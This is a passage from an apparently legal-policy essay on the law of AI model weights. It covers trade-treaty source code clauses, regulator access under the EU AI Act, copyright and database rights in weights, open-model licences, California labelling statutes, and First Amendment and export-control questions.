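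The USMCA's negotiators removed the mass-market limit on source code protection and extended the protection to algorithms, but they also let regulators and courts obtain both source code and algorithms. Irion objects that the word "specific" limits this access to individual cases, so a law requiring a code audit of every risky system before sale would not qualify. The EU–UK text instead sorts its exceptions by purpose. It lists competition authorities and online safety but omits regulators who deal with discrimination or ordinary product safety.

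Newer British agreements are looser. The UK–Ukraine text, which Jones and colleagues quote, drops the word "specific" and adds "conformity assessment" bodies, which check products against the rules, often before sale. Jones and colleagues call this significant progress, but the text still makes no allowance for trade unions, consumer groups or arbitrators who need the same information.

Kushe thinks the EU–India clause, published in February 2026, is a step back from the India–UK one because both of its exceptions are reactive, so India could examine a lending or medical system only after something had gone wrong. This is a strict reading, since the clause lists "inspections" and "examinations", and authorities in many industries inspect routinely. Kushe is more persuasive in pointing out that the India–UK footnote lets authorities make a company preserve its code for later investigation,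 while the EU–India text has no such provision.

### Whether weights, data and tests count as source code

None of the agreements that Irion studied defines source code. Under international law, an undefined treaty term takes its ordinary meaning, read in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Irion takes the ordinary meaning from the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines source code as a program in a source language.

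Under that meaning, all five clauses protect the training script and the inference code, though the CPTPP's clause covers only mass-market software. None protects the weights, which are numbers and not a program in any language, or the training data, which consist largely of other people's documents. The clauses also do not prevent an authority from testing the system, because a company that answers an inspector's questions reveals no code.

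Irion, like Jones and colleagues, fears that "source code" could be read more broadly. Irion argues that machine-generated code and graphical programming languages probably count, and that the interfaces an auditor would use to query a system are written in source code. Jones and colleagues add that computer scientists have no settled definition of the term and that people often call trained models "code", so a treaty panel might include even training data. But a customer who sends a request through an API never sees the program that handles it, so a duty to answer an inspector's requests is not a duty to disclose that program. A duty to build a standard interface is closer to what the treaties prohibit, though even the CPTPP lets a government require changes to code. The argument for including training data is weaker still, since data are not instructions.

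The best textual case for covering weights comes from the USMCA, which defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". A network with fixed weights fits this definition because it performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order every time. But the treaty's source code clause protects only an algorithm expressed in the source code. In a network that adds two to its input, the inference code contains the formula w·x + b, while the weights, w = 1 and b = 2, are in a separate file. If the developer pasted those two numbers into the program, the clause would protect them as part of the source code. An inspector would learn the same thing either way, so a rule that depends on which file holds the numbers does not fit networks well.

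The India–UK footnote, by contrast, excludes algorithms expressed in forms other than code, and the similar UK–Ukraine footnote gives prose as an example. Kushe reads the India–UK version as protecting a regulator's access to documentation such as model cards, which are short descriptions of how a developer trained and tested a model. By the same logic, weights would fall outside the clause, because they express what the network has learned in a form other than source code. The EU–India text has no such footnote, and Kushe argues that this lets companies claim protection for their logic in any form. But its clause mentions only source code, so that claim would have little basis.

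### The case for the clauses

The treaty's purpose supports a broad reading better than its wording does. Negotiators wanted to stop governments from extracting the valuable secret inside a foreign product. In ordinary software that secret is the source code, which lets a rival understand and improve the program, but in a neural network it is largely the weights. A government that obtained the weights could run the model the same day, whereas with only the training script it would still have to collect the data and pay for the training. Defenders of the clauses can fairly say that a treaty covering the script but not the weights protects the less valuable of the two.

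Critics reply that companies already have protection. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property covers copyright in programs and trade secrets, and companies can enforce the resulting national laws themselves. A source-code clause creates obligations only between governments, and a company normally cannot invoke it. Jones and colleagues also note that the governments accused of forcing disclosure have not signed such clauses. Irion makes a similar point about the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States, which have not been accused of forcing disclosure. These governments put the clause into their treaties with each other partly to establish a model for negotiations with countries that have been.

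It is hard to measure whether treaty clauses protecting source code work, because governments leave no record of demands they decide not to make. Jones and colleagues find little compelling evidence that the clauses add protection. The clauses ban both "transfer" and "access", even though an inspector could examine a model on the company's own computers, under a duty of confidentiality, without taking a copy. This would allow inspection with a lower risk of theft.

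In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for trade-treaty clauses that protect source code, saying it needed room to regulate AI and other digital technology. New Zealand stopped negotiating them after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that the CPTPP clause did not adequately address concerns about bias in algorithms and training data. The EU, Britain, Japan, Australia and Singapore have kept them. *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), a policy brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, argues that it is too early to know how much disclosure an effective audit requires, and so too early to fix limits on disclosure in treaties.

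### How trade commitments reached the EU AI Act

The EU has written trade clauses that protect source code, and it was also the first large jurisdiction to legislate for inspecting AI. Irion presented her warning about this conflict to members of the European Parliament and the Commission before the University of Amsterdam announced it in *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (February 2021). The Commission proposed the AI Act that April.

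In June 2022 Irion asked the Commission's trade department for five years of documents connecting digital trade with source code, algorithms or AI, and above all for any legal assessment of whether the clause was compatible with EU law. The correspondence is published online as *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs*, on a website that marks the request as partially successful. In 2023 Luca Bertuzzi reported on internal documents that Irion had obtained under freedom of information rules, in an article for the news site Euractiv titled *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*. In these documents, the trade department made several requests to the digital policy department about the draft AI Act. Euractiv concluded that the Commission had restricted the access of public authorities and external auditors to source code because of a digital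 trade agreement. It is unclear from the published correspondence whether Irion's 2022 request produced these documents.

A separate case confirms that Commission officials saw a connection between the AI Act and digital trade talks. In April 2023 a non-governmental organisation asked for the trade department's papers on the Act. The Commission identified fourteen documents and withheld two in full and parts of two others, arguing among other things that disclosure could weaken its position in digital trade talks, including those at the World Trade Organization. It released more in September 2024, after the Act had passed and some of the talks had ended, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access*.

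The trade department's effect on the Act is less clear. The 2021 proposal already gave market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, access only to source code that they needed and had requested with reasons. The adopted Act also requires them to exhaust other methods first. Trade commitments were not the only source of pressure for limits. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*, report objections that access would undermine trade secrets, some from Microsoft and Google, and do not mention trade treaties. The documents are good evidence that trade officials asked for limits, but weaker evidence that the Act would otherwise have allowed much broader access.

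### What the Act lets authorities see

Article 74 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, deals with high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants or screen job candidates. Paragraph 12 gives market surveillance authorities full access, including remotely, to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data they need for their work. Under paragraph 13, an authority can get access to source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has already exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient.

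For a neural network, it is sensible to examine data and tests before code, so the narrowing that Irion uncovered hinders an inspector less than it first appears. It matters more for the hand-written software around the network. Volkswagen's engines passed their tests because the software recognised when they were being tested. An authority facing a similar trick would have to show that testing was insufficient before it could read the code responsible.

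The larger gap is that neither paragraph mentions weights. An authority might argue that weights belong to the documentation or count as "source code", but the company could reasonably dispute either argument. General EU product law lets authorities buy a sample under a false name and reverse-engineer it. That helps when the network runs on the buyer's own device, but the operator of a cloud service never sends its weights to customers. The Act is clearer about what the organisations that certify some high-risk systems before sale can inspect. The 2021 proposal would have given them access to source code where necessary. Annex VII of the adopted Act instead gives them access, as a last resort, to the trained model and its relevant parameters.

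In its June 2025 proposals for simplifying the rules, DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, called for removing the provisions that give authorities access to source code.

### Protecting too much and asking for the wrong thing

A treaty panel could wrongly read "source code" as covering weights, data or interfaces. Under the CPTPP, an authority could then not demand the weights of a mass-market chatbot unless it won under the general exceptions, while under the USMCA it could still obtain them for a specific investigation. So far, Irion and Jones et al. have predicted this error from the treaties' wording, not from a decided dispute. Better drafting would prevent it. Jones et al. want a definition of source code that expressly excludes APIs. Kushe suggests that treaties should let authorities require companies to keep usage logs and test records, and should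 identify a fixed version to audit when a company keeps retraining its model.

Lawmakers make a different error when they ask for source code and expect to learn how a network behaves. Article 74(13) comes close to this, because it treats source code as the final and deepest level of inspection. The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), a resolution of May 2026, calls for trade agreements to preserve "the technical access needed by regulators", a phrase wide enough to cover weights and tests, but for independent researchers and civil society it asks only for source code and algorithms. Researchers given only these would have the bank's training script but still could not say whom the bank refuses. The resolution is not binding, but civil-society groups are raising the same concern about newer treaties. EDRi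 (2025), a network of digital-rights organisations, argues that the EU's digital trade agreements with Singapore and Korea do not fully fit the EU's own digital laws.

The Commission has largely avoided this second error for general-purpose AI models, which it supervises itself. Article 92 of the Act lets it evaluate a model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Read alone, that wording makes source code seem the obvious next step after an API. In July 2026 the Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The regulation lists access to source code separately from access to model weights. It also lists access to the computers that host the model and the ability to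 inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, and may require the provider to switch off logging that would track what the evaluators do.

Separating weights from source code also makes it easier for the Commission to comply with trade law. The EU–UK clause protects only software that a British person or company owns, so it does not protect an American provider. If the Commission asked a British provider for its training code, it would have to rely on an exception, perhaps the one for the safety of users online. If it asked for the weights, or for permission to run its own tests, the clause, read in its ordinary meaning, would not apply, and the Commission would learn more about what the model does.

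## Copyright in weights and the licences that depend on it

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model. Some developers publish their weights anyway, usually under a licence that sets out what people may do with them. A developer can enforce such a licence for ordinary software because it owns the copyright in the program, as in the dispute over DecoderPro. It is much less clear whether a developer owns copyright in its weights.

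### Are weights like object code?

Henderson and Lemley make the fullest case that copyright does not extend to weights. They accept the rule in *Apple v. Franklin* that object code is copyrightable, but think it makes sense only because object code is mostly a translation of something a person wrote.

Training does not start from a text of this kind. The developer chooses the data, architecture and settings, and a partly random process then sets billions of numbers. Henderson and Lemley compare this with the Copyright Office's 2023 policy on material made with AI. The Office registers a work only if a human had "creative control" over its expression and "actually formed" the elements of authorship. It likens someone who prompts an AI system to a client who instructs a commissioned artist. If a user asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style, the system picks the rhymes and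 the words. Henderson and Lemley think the developer is in much the same position, because the developer decides what the model should learn and the training process picks the numbers.

Henderson and Lemley also argue that weights are functional, like the procedures that copyright excludes. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the Second Circuit refused to protect the parts of a program that are necessarily incidental to its function. But they concede that defendants in such cases had generally copied an interface or a feature and written their own code around it, while someone who downloads weights copies the whole file. Copying a whole file of object code is infringement, even though object code is also functional. Functionality alone therefore does not distinguish weights from object code, and their case depends mostly on the lack of a human author.

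A developer could instead claim copyright in something connected with the weights, such as the training dataset or the inference code. American law protects a collection only if somebody selected or arranged it creatively, and scraping most of the public web and filtering it automatically shows little creativity. The claim to the inference code is stronger because people wrote it, but a user can run the same weights with other software. A developer could even write a text, train the model to memorise it, and claim that the weights contain a copy. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would try this, since authors who sue AI companies make the same argument about their own books.

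### Human choices and machine instructions

People make choices during training, and some of them affect how the model behaves. For example, researchers have trained models to answer from a particular political viewpoint by collecting texts that express it. The US Supreme Court held in 1884 that a photograph can have an author, even though a photographer doesn't place every grain of the image. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, mentions the similar argument that high-level control over training could be enough for authorship, but notes that the outcome of training is often unpredictable and impossible to interpret.

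The comparison with photography also has a weakness. A photographer's choices of pose and light are visible in the picture, but a developer's choices show mainly in how the model behaves, and copyright does not protect a program's behaviour. The argument for authorship is much stronger when a person designs the computation. If a programmer writes a program and compiles it into weights with Tracr, the weights are a translation of what the programmer wrote, and the reasoning in *Apple v. Franklin* applies directly.

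Another objection starts from the statutory definition of a program as instructions for a computer. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on free speech, describes weights as "instructions to a machine, not a human" and finds them closer to object code than to source code. If that is right, weights may fit the definition, but the definition does not grant protection. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that Congress meant programs to count as literary works when it added the definition in 1980, but never wrote this into the Act. Like any other work, a program needs an author to be protected. If a random number generator happened to print a working sequence of machine instructions, the resulting program would have no copyright because it had no author.

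According to the Wolters Kluwer post, the functional argument is harder to answer than the authorship argument. The post relies on a 2010 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that an element is not original if its technical function dictates its form, and reasons that a weight can be expressed only as its own value. That is true of a single number, but different sets of weights can make a whole network do the same job. If a network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another, the pairs 2 and 3, 3 and 2, and 6 and 1 all multiply the input by six. Large networks have far more equivalent versions. The developer still has a problem, because nobody chose among these versions. The one that training produced depended on the random starting weights and the order of the data.

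### The European database right

EU law gives developers another possible claim that US law does not. The Database Directive of 1996 protects anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database, even if the work involved no creativity. For 15 years, the maker can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents. The Wolters Kluwer post argues that weights could qualify. This would help licensors a great deal, because the right binds even people who never agreed to a licence. It could also reach a company that fine-tunes the model and distributes the result, as long as a substantial part of the original remains.

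The directive defines a database as a collection of independent materials that users can access individually. In a 2004 case about football fixtures, the Court of Justice required that the materials be separable without losing their informative value. The Wolters Kluwer post relies on a broader decision from 2015, which treated a topographical map as a database and judged the value of its data by how useful they are to anyone interested in them. But a cyclist can still use a location taken from a map, whereas a single weight taken from a language model, such as 0.0137, has no informative value on its own because its effect depends on the other weights.

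The investment requirement is harder to meet. In *BHB v William Hill* (2004), a dispute over horse-racing data, the court counted money spent on finding and collecting existing materials but not money spent on creating them. Training is expensive, but it creates the weights. The Wolters Kluwer post suggests that the numbers already exist, both in the abstract and in the training data, so training only collects them. By that reasoning, almost any new data would count as collected, including the racing lists in *BHB*, because the horses already had names. The post also suggests that training arranges the data and so counts as investment in presenting them. This is more plausible, but weights make the training data harder to consult.

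Even a court that accepted all of this could protect only makers based in the EU, so a French company could stop someone from copying its weights, but an American or Chinese company with an identical file could not. Many of the most downloaded open-weight models come from companies based outside the EU, such as Meta, Google and Alibaba. A developer might also struggle to argue in one case that its weights are instructions and in another that they are a collection of independent data.

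### What a licence loses without copyright

*The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights*, an article in the Indian legal publication The Leaflet, argues that contracts are the last real protection for weights. CreativeML Open RAIL-M, a licence from August 2022 for the image generator Stable Diffusion, shows how much weaker that protection is than copyright. Like other "responsible AI" licences, it lets people use and share the model but forbids certain uses, including harassing people and providing "medical advice and medical results interpretation". Anyone who passes the model on must attach the same restrictions.

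Suppose a man uses Stable Diffusion to make humiliating pictures of his neighbour. If copyright covers the weights, the developer can sue him for infringement only if the ban on harassment is a condition of his permission to use the model, rather than just a promise. That depends on the term's wording, as it did in *Jacobsen*, and also on its subject. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), players of the online game World of Warcraft had broken its rules by using software that played for them. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not copyright infringement, because the rule had too little to do with the rights that copyright gives, such as the right to copy. A ban on harassment has the same weakness, whereas the DecoderPro terms in *Jacobsen* concerned what people had to do when they copied and changed the code. Many responsible-use terms might therefore be mere promises even if copyright covered the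 weights, and without copyright they can only be promises.

The man may also never have made the promise. Users have to click to accept the terms when they download Stable Diffusion from its official page, but he may have found a copy that someone else had posted without the licence. Copyright would still apply to him, because he would have no permission to copy the file, but a contract would not, because he never agreed to one. Henderson and Lemley found Stable Diffusion on a third-party site that showed no terms at all, and they report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. The developer could sue the person who posted the copy, but would find it hard to prove its losses from the breach.

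Most popular models carry no such terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as of January 2026. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable-use policy, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licences. A policy can also conflict with the licence. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache-2.0, which grants broad rights without restricting use, and the models' own documentation does not mention the policy. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy binds anyone.

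Even a user who clicked to accept the terms may have a defence. Federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. This can happen even when the copied material has no copyright, because one purpose of the rule is to stop private parties from locking up what Congress left free. American courts disagree about how it applies to contracts:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a telephone directory on disc. It reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, so it is not equivalent to copyright, which binds everyone.
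- In 2022 the Second Circuit went the other way. The lyrics site Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was really an attempt to control copying.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California trial judge asked whether the social network X's terms undermined the purposes of copyright law. He held that they did, because X was using standard terms to control posts that its users owned.

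The ban on harassment in Open RAIL-M would probably survive under the *ProCD* approach, and Henderson and Lemley think it has a fair chance elsewhere too. The ban concerns harm to other people, whereas Genius and X were trying to control copying. The California judge also accepted that copyright law does not displace state privacy laws. Licence terms that stop people from building competing models are the most likely to fail.

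The Eleventh Circuit held in 2004 that copyright law does not preempt claims over ideas, because ideas lie outside its subject matter. If a court treated weights as merely a procedure, a contract claim over them might escape preemption for the same reason. Henderson and Lemley consider the decision wrong and hope that other courts will ignore it.

### What courts have tested

Courts have tested several of these rules on other material. They have settled that copyright protects object code, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023) a federal court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image whose applicant had named a machine as its author. They have also ruled on website terms that prohibit scraping. But in 2026 Chae and colleagues still found no settled precedent on copyright in weights, and the European argument for a database right relies on cases about fixtures, races and maps.

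Responsible-use licences have rarely been tested in court either. Henderson and Lemley point out that Stable Diffusion's developer did not sue even when people plainly used the model to make sexual images of others without their consent. The closest thing to enforcement was in 2023, when Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model. Meta gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. Many developers have a reason to avoid a test case, because they train on data scraped from sites whose terms forbid it, and a ruling that such terms are enforceable could be used against them.

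Public authorities can act against misuse of a model without relying on its licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued under California's law on unfair business practices, targeting the operators of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images without consent. Developers that keep their weights on their own servers are also in a stronger position, because trade-secret law can protect a file that stays secret and the main federal hacking statute covers breaking in to steal it. Neither gives much protection to weights that the developer has published.

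### Policies that relied on licences

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, consulted the public on open-weight models, asking among other things whether they could make AI less fair in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. Meta answered that it had published guides to responsible use, and that the Llama 2 acceptable-use policy "prohibits specific high risk use cases". Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it filtered its training data and adjusted its models before release, and that licences for its most capable models banned a range of unlawful or misleading uses. Neither answer, as Henderson and Lemley quote them, explains how the company would enforce its terms. The agency's report that July mentioned the possibility of a government body reviewing and approving model licences before release.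 Official approval would not make a licence bind people who later obtain the weights if it could not otherwise bind them.

California went further and required certain licence terms by law. The *California AI Transparency Act*, enacted in 2024 as SB 942, required large providers of generative AI to label AI-generated images, video and audio, and to bind their licensees by contract to keep the labels. A provider that learned that a licensee had disabled the labels had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

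Revoking a licence works for a model that the provider runs on its own computers, because the provider can close the user's account. It also works, to a degree, for downloaded software, because anyone who goes on copying the program without permission infringes copyright. With downloaded weights, revocation may take nothing away, because the user may never have needed permission. The drafters partly covered this gap by putting the duty to stop in the Act itself, so the state could seek an injunction against a licensee. But the duty applied only to licensees, and someone who got the weights from a third party might not be one. The Apache licence also describes its grant of rights as irrevocable.

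The rule did not last long. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. A note from that month by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), still lists the 96-hour deadline among the provider's duties. Legislators were already working on a replacement, SB 1000. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft would have kept the contract and cut the deadline to 48 hours. A coalition led by GitHub, the code-hosting site, publicly objected to the revocation clause, which critics called incompatible with open-source licences. According to the technology blog The Build, the free-software advocate Bradley Kuhn replied that GitHub had misunderstood the mechanics and that the systems at issue were not free software anyway.

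SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately, so the earlier 96-hour rule was in force for 59 days. The final text (CalMatters, 2026) drops the compulsory contract term and instead requires the provider to tell licensees about their duties under the Act. When the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice. A licensee that receives the notice must fix the system or stop using it and any copies, and report back within 96 hours. If the licensee does neither, or fails to report, the provider must tell the state's Attorney General. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) that providers have no duty to monitor licensees.

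This largely follows Henderson and Lemley's advice to put limits on the use of AI in statutes instead of private terms. A licensee who ignores a notice now breaks state law, whether or not copyright protects the weights. But the change is incomplete, because the duty to stop depends on the notice. If a provider ends the authorisation without sending one, only the licence can stop the user. The Act also still refers to licensees, so it may not cover people who download a re-uploaded copy. Courts are unlikely to rule on the error in the old rule, because SB 1000 bars pending lawsuits over conduct that is no longer a violation.

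AB 853 also regulates the websites that distribute models. It defines a "GenAI hosting platform" as a site or app that offers "the source code or model weights" of a generative AI system for download. By naming weights separately, California avoided the gap in the EU AI Act's rules for market surveillance authorities. From 1 January 2027, a platform must not knowingly offer a system that does not place the required labels. SB 1000 kept the definition but removed providers' threshold of one million monthly users, so the labelling duty now covers small developers too. The Build warned in August that platforms might respond by blocking models or refusing uploads without a guarantee.

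The duty in the hosting rule concerns a system, but the definition covers a file. Some developers train a model to mark its images, so the mark comes from the weights. Others add the label with ordinary code that runs after the network has produced the image. In that case, a platform that hosts only the weights can't tell whether the people who download them will add a label. Even a mark that comes from the weights may not last, since a user can fine-tune the model to remove it. The Act requires labels only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and it doesn't define what that means for a model that anyone can alter. The penalty is $5,000 per violation.

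## Is publishing weights speech, software or technology?

A licence affects what people may do with weights after their release. A government that fears a model's abilities may want to prevent the release itself, and could use export controls, which require official permission to send sensitive goods or information abroad. In the United States, however, a ban on publication may violate the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. American courts faced this conflict in the 1990s over encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them.

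### The encryption cases

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in two programs written in C, and later in English instructions that translated the programs almost word for word. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, it replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" the paper, the programs or the instructions.

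Bernstein sued, and a district judge held in 1996 that his source code was speech. She thought object code was protected too, because "the object program still contains the text of the source program".

The Commerce Department then took over the licensing of non-military encryption. Under its rules, posting encryption software on the internet counted as an export if foreigners could reach it. Source code was exempt in print but not on a floppy disk, and the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these rules were a prior restraint, meaning that people needed the government's permission before they could speak. The panel objected that officials had "boundless discretion". Officials normally had 90 days to decide an application,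 but there was no deadline once it went to the President, and no court could review the final decision.

The panel reasoned more narrowly than the district judge. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and it declined to rule on object code. It also rejected the government's argument that the rules targeted only what the code did, because programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to run. One of the three judges dissented, viewing source code as mainly a functional tool.

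The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. Before the court ruled again, the government allowed Bernstein to post his paper and code. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it.

The leading ruling still in force on encryption code is the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but might need a licence to export it electronically. The trial judge thought the code's function overshadowed its expressive side. The Sixth Circuit reversed, comparing source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It held that a medium's usefulness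 does not remove its protection as speech, but does affect how far the government may regulate it. The government must show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules passed this test, because the government had just amended them.

A court can treat code as speech and still restrict its distribution. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a program that removed the copy protection on DVDs. The court agreed that the First Amendment covered the program's source code, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order was aimed at what the program did and affected speech only incidentally.

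Neither the Ninth Circuit panel nor the Sixth Circuit ruled on object code. The Sixth Circuit described it only as binary digits a processor can execute directly. The district judge's reason for protecting object code does not apply to weights. A compiler translates a program's instructions into object code, but a trained network's weights do not contain the text of the training code.

### The arguments about weights

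In the US government's 2024 consultation on open-weight models, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a joint comment signed by many academics and civil-society groups. Relying on the source code cases, they warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

The case for protecting weights as speech is strongest in research. A scientist who claims that a model has learned a skill can describe the training in prose, but other scientists need the weights to check the claim on the same model. The Sixth Circuit similarly called source code the most precise way for programmers to communicate ideas about cryptography, and it did not matter to the court that most people could not read it.

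Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the source code cases do not extend to model weights. In his view, courts protect code when people use it much as they use ordinary language and its expressive role outweighs its practical one. Weights are mainly instructions to a machine for turning an input into an output. He prints the Python code for a toy network beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can learn almost nothing from reading the weights. He considers weights closer to object code, which programmers rarely read.

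He also borrows an objection that the law professor Orin Kerr made to the *Junger* decision, which is that everything conveys information about itself. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make selling padlocks a form of speech. If conveying information were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover nearly all conduct.

Weights might still count as scientific data, which can be just as unreadable. Rozenshtein accepts that weights are in some sense a compressed version of the training data, but replies that people mostly use them to run a model, not to describe the world. He also accepts that publishing weights could itself carry a message, for example as a protest against AI regulation, though the government could still restrict it for an important reason unrelated to the message. A ban might also interfere with the rights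 of people who use models to write or learn, just as a ban on a video game would violate players' rights even if its object code is not speech. He answers that most people use models through a company's servers and do not need the weights. That answer is weaker for a journalist who cannot send confidential documents to a company, or a researcher who needs to watch a model's activations.

The main legal difficulty with Rozenshtein's argument is that he weighs function against expression at the outset, to decide whether the First Amendment applies at all. The trial judge in *Junger* did the same, and the Sixth Circuit reversed him. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, a court would first ask whether weights communicate anything to people who know how to study them, and would consider their practical power only when judging the government's reasons for regulating them. Rozenshtein can reply that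 the Sixth Circuit was discussing a language that programmers read and write, and that weights fail even this first test. His own wording leaves some room to argue that weights are partly expressive, since he first calls them "solely" machine-readable instructions but later says that they serve "primarily" as instructions and that there is no clear line between speech and non-speech.

### Four hard cases

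If a researcher printed a network's weights in a paper, the paper would plainly be speech, and a requirement to license it would look much like the one Bernstein faced. But a reader could scan the tables and run the network, and the government reserved the right to restrict scannable code for that reason. The Breakout network from the Turing Institute's experiments has 20,486 weights, which would fill about 41 pages at 500 numbers a page, while the larger Olmo 3 model would need 64 million pages. An exemption for print would therefore protect small networks and be useless for large ones, and no one would have to decide whether weights are speech.

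Some networks are small enough to read. Anyone who knows the formula of the toy network that adds two can see what it does from its weights, 1 and 2, so those weights communicate an idea. Kerr would say that "add two" communicates it better. But the same would be true of a C program that adds two, and the Sixth Circuit protected source code even though a programmer could have explained it in prose. A rule that weights are never speech is therefore too broad. The example is weak evidence about a model with billions of weights, because nobody can yet read most of what training has stored in them.

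A fine-tuning difference file contains only the changes to a base model. If someone retrains the toy network to add three, the file contains "w: 0, b: +1", and a reader can see exactly what changed. In large models, developers often store the changes to a table of weights as two much narrower tables whose product is the full change. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers, while two narrow tables with eight columns each together have only 65,536. The difference file resembles a software patch, but a programmer can read a patch to source code to see what it does, whereas the narrow tables are as hard to interpret as the weights they change.

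A file of changes to a model's weights does nothing without the base model, though that hardly matters if anyone can download the base model. Suppose the file removes a model's safeguards, and a researcher publishes it to prove that they are weak. Publishing it conveys a message, but the researcher could make the same point by describing the method and reporting the test results. Under the reasoning in *Corley*, a court could accept that the file is partly speech and still uphold a narrow restriction on it.

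Annotated weights are the most difficult case. Suppose researchers publish a model with notes explaining which patterns in its activations correspond to which ideas, and which weights produce those patterns. The notes are speech under any interpretation. A government could try to restrict only the weights, as it might order a working program removed from an article about it. But the claims in the notes are about those particular weights, so the weights are also scientific evidence, and nobody outside the project can check the claims without them.

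The Sixth Circuit's approach deals with these cases better than a fixed rule that weights are, or are not, speech. It would let the government act against a dangerous model if the government could show a real harm. The government would also have to justify restricting the Breakout network, which it could hardly do. The drawback is that regulators would have to give reasons for every restriction. If courts also followed the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, a licensing system for publication would need clear criteria, deadlines and court review. If Rozenshtein is right, Congress could generally omit these safeguards.

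### A technology classification for weights

The US government first added model weights to its export controls in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did so in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted sales of advanced chips. The rule created a new export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly a hundred times the training compute of the larger Olmo 3 model. Sending such weights to anyone abroad required a licence, with exceptions for certain companies in 18 friendly countries.

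American export law divides controlled items into commodities, software and technology, and the letter in an item's classification shows its group. Junger's programs fell under 5D002, where D stands for software. The E in 4E091 stands for technology, which the governing statute defines as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. Typical examples are blueprints and manufacturing instructions.

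Weights fit this definition only loosely. A reader learns almost nothing from a weights file, unlike a blueprint, which shows an engineer how to build something. The weights are arguably information necessary for using software, since the inference code needs them to work. BIS's explanation describes AI models as "software programs" and the weights as parameters within them, which separates the weights from the code better than the treaty clauses on source code do.

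The label can also matter inside the United States. Under the general export rules, a company that gives a foreign employee in California access to controlled technology or source code has "exported" it to the employee's country, even though nothing crosses a border. Giving the same employee object code does not count as an export. The difference makes sense for ordinary programs, because people can learn how a program works by reading its source code, while object code mostly lets them learn how to run it. Weights are like object code in this respect, but classifying them as technology puts them under the same rule as source code.

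In other ways the rule suited neural networks well. It covered weights produced abroad with controlled American chips, and *The Parting Blow*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that such weights remained controlled after fine-tuning or quantising. This was sensible because the altered model keeps most of the original's abilities. The rule also had a separate compute test for models built on open-weight ones. The operative text of the *AI Diffusion Rule* warned cloud companies that weights are likely to leave the country "due to their digital nature", and told them to ask foreign customers who train such models whether they plan to export the weights.

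### What "published" does to a weights file

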